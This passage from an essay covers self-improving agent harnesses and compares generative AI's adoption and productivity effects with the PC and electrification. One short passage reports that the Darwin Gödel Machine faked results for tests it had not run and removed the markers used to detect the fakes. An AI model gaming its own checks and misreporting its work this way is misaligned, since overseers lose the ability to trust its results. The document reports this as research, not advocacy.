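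A useful tool can be saved and used again. In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft with GPT-4. Voyager wrote small programs for jobs such as making a pickaxe, kept the ones that worked, and combined them into longer ones. A different agent, AutoGPT, also did better when the researchers gave it these programs. Commercial products have begun to do something similar. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses and found, for the first time in the study, skills that agents had written themselves.

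### Models that improve their own harness

The next step is to let a model rewrite the whole harness. Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code. Each new version attempted a set of programming problems, and the system kept an archive of versions to build on. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change, but the agent's score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%, partly because it had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files.

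The 30-point gain came entirely from changes to the harness, which the model wrote itself. The gain is less impressive given that harnesses built by engineers had already brought the same model to between 49% and 54% on the full benchmark. The agent had roughly caught up with them from a poor start. It also cheated once when it was asked to stop inventing results for tests it had not run, by removing the markers researchers were using to detect the invented results.

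*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), by Lin and colleagues, started from a harness whose only tool was the command line. In each round, an agent studied records of earlier runs, edited the harness and predicted which tasks the edit would fix. The next round tested the prediction. Over ten rounds, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Lin and colleagues then added each kind of change to the original harness separately. Middleware here means code that runs automatically around the model's steps, for example to check a result before the agent stops.

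| Part added to the original harness | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory | +5.6 points |
| Tools | +3.3 points |
| Middleware | +2.2 points |
| System prompt | −2.3 points |

The separate changes add up to 8.8 points, but combined they gained only 7.3, so some overlapped or interfered with each other. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, each worth about 1.1 points, so the separate results amount to gains of five, three and two tasks and a loss of two. These differences are too small to rank the changes with any confidence. They do suggest that the improvement came from working code and stored experience, and that better-worded instructions alone were not enough.

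A loop like this may also fit the harness to the quirks of one benchmark. Barbaste and colleagues point out that the finished harness also worked with models from other families, which is the best evidence against that explanation.

Seong and colleagues propose a framework that would go one level higher. An inner loop would improve a harness for one task, ranking each version by whether it succeeds and then by how long it takes. An outer loop would run the inner one on many tasks and rewrite the instructions of the agents that judge and edit the harness. They would measure success by how quickly the system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. But their definition of a harness includes the choice of model, so if the editing agent only switched to a better model, that would count as a better harness.

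### Credit for a tool that a model wrote

Whether a tool written by a model should be credited to the model or to the infrastructure depends partly on when the model wrote it. If an agent writes a script during a test, within the test's limits on time and information, the script is part of the model's answer. It would be odd to penalize the model for solving a problem in Python rather than in words.

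A tool that an agent saves from earlier work is infrastructure in later tasks, just as it would be if an engineer had written it. For example, an agent that spent a week building a library for reading invoices starts the next invoice with an advantage that a fresh copy of the model does not have. A fair comparison would either remove the library or count the week spent building it.

In a 2023 experiment, Tianle Cai and colleagues had GPT-4 write a small program for each of several kinds of reasoning problem, then gave the programs to GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model. With them, GPT-3.5 did about as well as GPT-4 on those problems. But the programs helped only with the kinds of problem GPT-4 had written them for. GPT-4 was still the more general model, because it could have written another program for a new kind.

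So when a model builds a tool, the evidence that the model is general comes more from the building than from the tool. People usually credit programmers in the same way. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because models use other tools to write tools. In the experiments with evolving harnesses, people also chose the benchmark, wrote the first version of the harness and set up the loop.

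Computers have helped write software since the early 1950s, when Grace Hopper's A-0 system assembled programs from a library of routines. IBM's FORTRAN compiler followed in 1957 and turned formulas into machine instructions. In 1962 Timothy Hart and Michael Levin, at MIT, wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and used it to translate its own code. Each of these programs automated work that people had been doing by hand, as one would expect from the ladder of generality, but nobody credited the compilers for the programs they translated.

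A compiler translates a program that somebody has already specified. It does not write new tools to prevent mistakes that its users keep making. ATLAS, which Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra developed at the University of Tennessee in the late 1990s, is a closer precedent for models that build their own tools. When someone installed it on a new computer, ATLAS generated many versions of a routine for multiplying matrices, timed them all and kept the fastest, without a person choosing among them.

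But Whaley and Dongarra had decided in advance what ATLAS could vary, such as the size of the blocks into which it divided a matrix. ATLAS had no way to determine that the user needed a different routine. Agents that rewrite harnesses choose what to build as well as how to build it, and may add a memory store or a new check on finished work. Engineers used to choose what to build, and compilers never automated that decision.

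## Adoption and productivity compared with the personal computer

Economists compare AI with earlier computing by measuring how quickly people start using it and how soon it raises productivity. A technology fundamentally different from the personal computer might spread faster or raise productivity sooner. Generative AI has spread faster by most measures, but that may be mainly because people already owned nearly everything they needed to use it. It is too early to tell whether it will raise productivity sooner.

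### Surveys of who uses AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming made the best-known comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August and November 2024 they surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online, and weighted the answers to match the working-age population. They modelled their questions on a 1984 Census Bureau survey that asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. They asked the same about generative AI, and then asked about use outside work. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of generative AI and counted as non-users.

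Online surveys can attract people unusually comfortable with technology, so Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27% of working-age adults in Pew's sample had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so their sample probably doesn't overstate use by much.

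The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) reports that 45% of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. An earlier draft put the figure just under 40%. About 20% used a PC three years after IBM launched its first one, and the internet reached 20% in its second year. The draft found that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, but the journal version reports that it spread faster.

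The survey now runs every quarter. The first two rows below come from the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and the others come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
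| Workers who use it for their job | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Share of work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Most other surveys also find that use is growing. But a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall in use at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

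### Which year to start counting from

Bick and colleagues measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. They chose these starting points partly on the basis of answers from ChatGPT. They acknowledge that the Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale in 1977. Counting from that year would make the PC's spread look slower.

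Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start counting earlier for both technologies, from the first usable product. They take these products to be the computers of 1977 and GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. By this count, AI took seven years to reach 45% of workers, and computers took 16 years to reach 46%, in 1993.

The two choices of starting date give four possible comparisons. The table shows how many times faster AI reached about 45% of workers.

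| | AI from ChatGPT (3.5 years) | AI from GPT-2 (7 years) |
|---|---|---|
| PC from 1981 (12 years) | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |
| PC from 1977 (16 years) | 4.6 times | 2.3 times |

AI spread faster than the PC in every case, although its lead varies widely. By 2001, six years after the commercial internet began, 42% of American workers used the internet at work. AI spread much faster than that counting from ChatGPT's release, but at about the same speed counting from GPT-2's.

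However, GPT-2 is a poor match for the Apple II. In 1977 anyone with enough money could buy an Apple II in a shop, while GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside programming used. Starting in 2020, when OpenAI began offering businesses access to GPT-3, would be easier to defend and would put AI's speed between the two estimates.

The 1984 figure for computers overstates how quickly the PC spread. The Census Bureau asked about any computer, so some of the 25% of workers who answered yes were using terminals connected to mainframes, which offices had owned for years.

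### Hours of use, prices and business software

*Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Narayanan called the original study a "hype case study". He pointed out that its users could include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month. People who spent thousands of dollars on an early PC used it much more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that, depending on the measure, AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981 (more than $5,000 in today's money), while ChatGPT has always had a free version.

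A rough calculation supports their point about hours. In spring 2026, people used AI in 6.3% of American work hours. The 1984 figures don't include hours, but if the 25% of workers who used a computer did so for a quarter of their time, they used computers in about 6.3% of all work hours too (0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.063). Many of those workers were secretaries and clerks, who may well have used a computer for more than a quarter of the day. AI may therefore have been used in a smaller share of work hours more than three years after ChatGPT's release than computers were three years after the IBM PC's. However, businesses had been using computers since the 1950s.

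Detailed figures also show that most people use AI for only part of their work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI use as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. The researchers also asked about individual tasks, such as preparing research reports. Fewer than 3% of the tasks were ones for which most of the people who do them use AI. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which suggests that people need time to learn where it helps.

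In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that surveys of individuals leave out business use through APIs and probably miss the heaviest users. The point about APIs is correct. If an insurer's software sends every claim to a model, the model may do much of the work without any employee using AI personally. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that businesses handed over whole tasks in 77% of their API use of Anthropic's models, compared with about half of conversations in its chatbot. But the 1984 survey also missed automated work, such as payrolls that mainframes calculated overnight. Counting automated use would raise the figures for both AI and computers, and nobody knows which would rise more.

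Surveys of companies can include some of this use. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of workers were using it for their jobs (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The figure for firms, which comes from the Census, counts a small shop as much as a large bank, which helps explain the gap. Employees also often start using AI before their employer formally adopts it. The share of firms had reached 24% by October 2026 (Esposito and Zhang), but neither figure for firms shows how much each firm used AI.

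### Why electric motors took decades to raise productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 that people could have said the same about electricity in 1900. Thomas Edison had opened his first power stations almost two decades earlier, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about two more decades for them to supply half.

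In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Factory owners arranged machines around the shafts, often on several floors to keep the shafts short. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the later change to a separate motor for each machine. Factories no longer needed heavy ceilings to support the shafts, so companies could build cheaper plants on one floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest.

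These gains usually required a new building, and owners had little reason to tear down old factories that still worked. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new ones. David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, measured the results in American manufacturing using total factor productivity, which is output relative to both labour and capital. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. That adds up to less than 35% over the three decades and more than 60% over the 1920s.

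David estimated that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. He also warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally. Factories eventually wear out and owners have to replace them, but a company can keep its records and office routines indefinitely. A firm that relies on information may therefore have even less reason to reorganise than a factory owner did.

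### Complementary invention and the productivity J-curve

Electric motors raised productivity only alongside what David later called "ancillary innovations", such as the new factory layouts. In 1996, Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied the same process in business computing. Networks of smaller computers had become a cheaper alternative to mainframes, but many large companies were slow to switch. The slowest generally had the most complicated computing, with programs written for their own needs. Their main expense was redesigning their programs and routines for the new machines.

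Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) showed how this work can distort productivity figures. Suppose a firm with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. If it moves ten employees to preparing data and redesigning jobs around AI, and sales fall to $9 million, measured productivity falls by 10% because everybody still works the same hours. The firm has produced a better way of working, worth perhaps $1 million, but the statistics don't include this in output.

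The next year the ten employees return to their usual jobs, and the new methods raise sales to $11 million. Measured productivity jumps by 22%. If the statistics had counted the first year's investment as output, productivity would have stayed level and then risen by 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this dip and climb in measured productivity a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. They estimated that counting such hidden investments related to computer hardware and software would have made measured US total factor productivity 15.9% higher in 2017.

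The J-curve also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. They could mean that firms are investing in changes that will raise productivity later, or that the technology does little for them. Esposito and Zhang describe a similar problem with employment. They found that, up to early 2026, job gains and losses did not clearly differ between industries more and less exposed to language models. But in their model, the gradual spread of AI would reduce paid hours by 0.23% at most, which is too little to distinguish from no effect in the data.

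### Evidence on AI and productivity in 2026

Workers' estimates of the time AI saves them suggest a modest productivity gain. In 2024 Bick and colleagues used a standard economic model to convert time savings of 1.4% of all work hours into a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, the 2.2% that workers reported in 2026 would mean a gain of about 1.7%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. Growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% a year over the following decade, when computers finally seemed to raise productivity. The estimated effect of AI is about a third of that increase.

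People can misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust self-reports. Workers may also spend the time they save on a longer break, which doesn't raise output. On the other hand, the estimates leave out work that companies automate without any employee using AI.

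The best evidence from official statistics compares industries. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with higher AI use have had faster productivity growth in recent years, and that the relationship was about equally strong in the US and Europe. This does not establish that AI caused the faster growth, because industries that adopt AI early, such as software and finance, also tend to invest heavily in other technology and may have grown faster even without AI.

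Company leaders have reported much smaller effects. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed thousands of senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for a paper published in February 2026. More than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, though on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. An executive may not notice a gain of 1% or 2%, so these answers don't rule out the effect that workers' estimates suggest, but they are harder to reconcile with large gains across the economy.

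If AI did cause the faster growth in those industries, it started to raise their productivity within about four years of ChatGPT's release. National US productivity began to accelerate 14 years after the release of the IBM PC. But these intervals are not directly comparable, because individual industries could have gained from computers well before the national figures improved.

### What earlier technologies had already built

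Early PC owners had to buy an expensive machine and usually a printer and software. People who wanted the internet at home in the 1990s needed a computer, a modem and a monthly subscription. To use ChatGPT in 2022, most people needed only the phone or computer they already had. About 97% of working-age Americans lived in a household with internet access that year. OpenAI could run the model in Microsoft's existing data centres and sell subscriptions through ordinary card payments.

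Bick and colleagues' draft allows a rough test of how much price affected adoption. Outside work, about 34% of adults used generative AI in 2024, while 5% had used a computer at home in 1984. At work the figures were much closer, at 27% and 25%. Employers paid for office computers, so price was a much smaller obstacle for the people using them. Newer figures put AI use at work at about 32% in late 2024, which still leaves a much smaller gap than the one outside work. Price may not be the only reason for the gap outside work, since home computers in 1984 had far fewer uses than a chatbot does.

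Technologies have also spread in roughly the order one would expect if existing infrastructure sets the pace. Esposito and Zhang compare use at home, counting from each technology's first usable product. AI took five to six years to reach 39% to 45% of adults, and home internet access reached a similar share of households in five. PC ownership took 22 years and electricity took 26. Electricity companies had to build power stations, run cables along streets and wire houses, while early internet providers could use existing telephone lines.

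Fast adoption is weak evidence that AI differs in kind from earlier computing, because a useful free product would probably have spread quickly on existing phones and networks either way. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that AI has spread exceptionally fast, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, sooner than Instagram or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast at first. Nobody considers either product a new kind of technology, and Threads could sign up people who already had Instagram accounts.

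Infrastructure doesn't explain why AI became popular when it did, because the phones, networks and data centres were already there in 2021, when few people used language models. It also doesn't explain why people kept using them. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of generative AI users now use it weekly, although only about a quarter use it daily. This shows that many people find AI useful, as they did the spreadsheet.

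Existing networks make AI easy to reach, but they do much less to help a company reorganise around it. Appel and colleagues found that a model needs the right background information to do complex work. At some firms this information is scattered across old systems or known only to employees, so gathering it may require expensive changes to data and organisation. In this respect, such a firm is like a factory that bought an electric motor but kept its shafts and belts.

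AI could nevertheless do some of the reorganising itself. According to Appel and colleagues, the economist Anton Korinek has observed that AI may speed up its own spread by finding new ways to use a technology, which skilled employees once did. For example, a model can write the software that connects a firm's old records to a new system, whereas an electric motor could not design a factory. So far, though, Narayanan sees only moderately faster software releases at companies where AI writes nearly all the code. If companies began to complete in months the kind of reorganisation that took factories decades, that would be much better evidence of a difference in kind than the number of people who use a chatbot.
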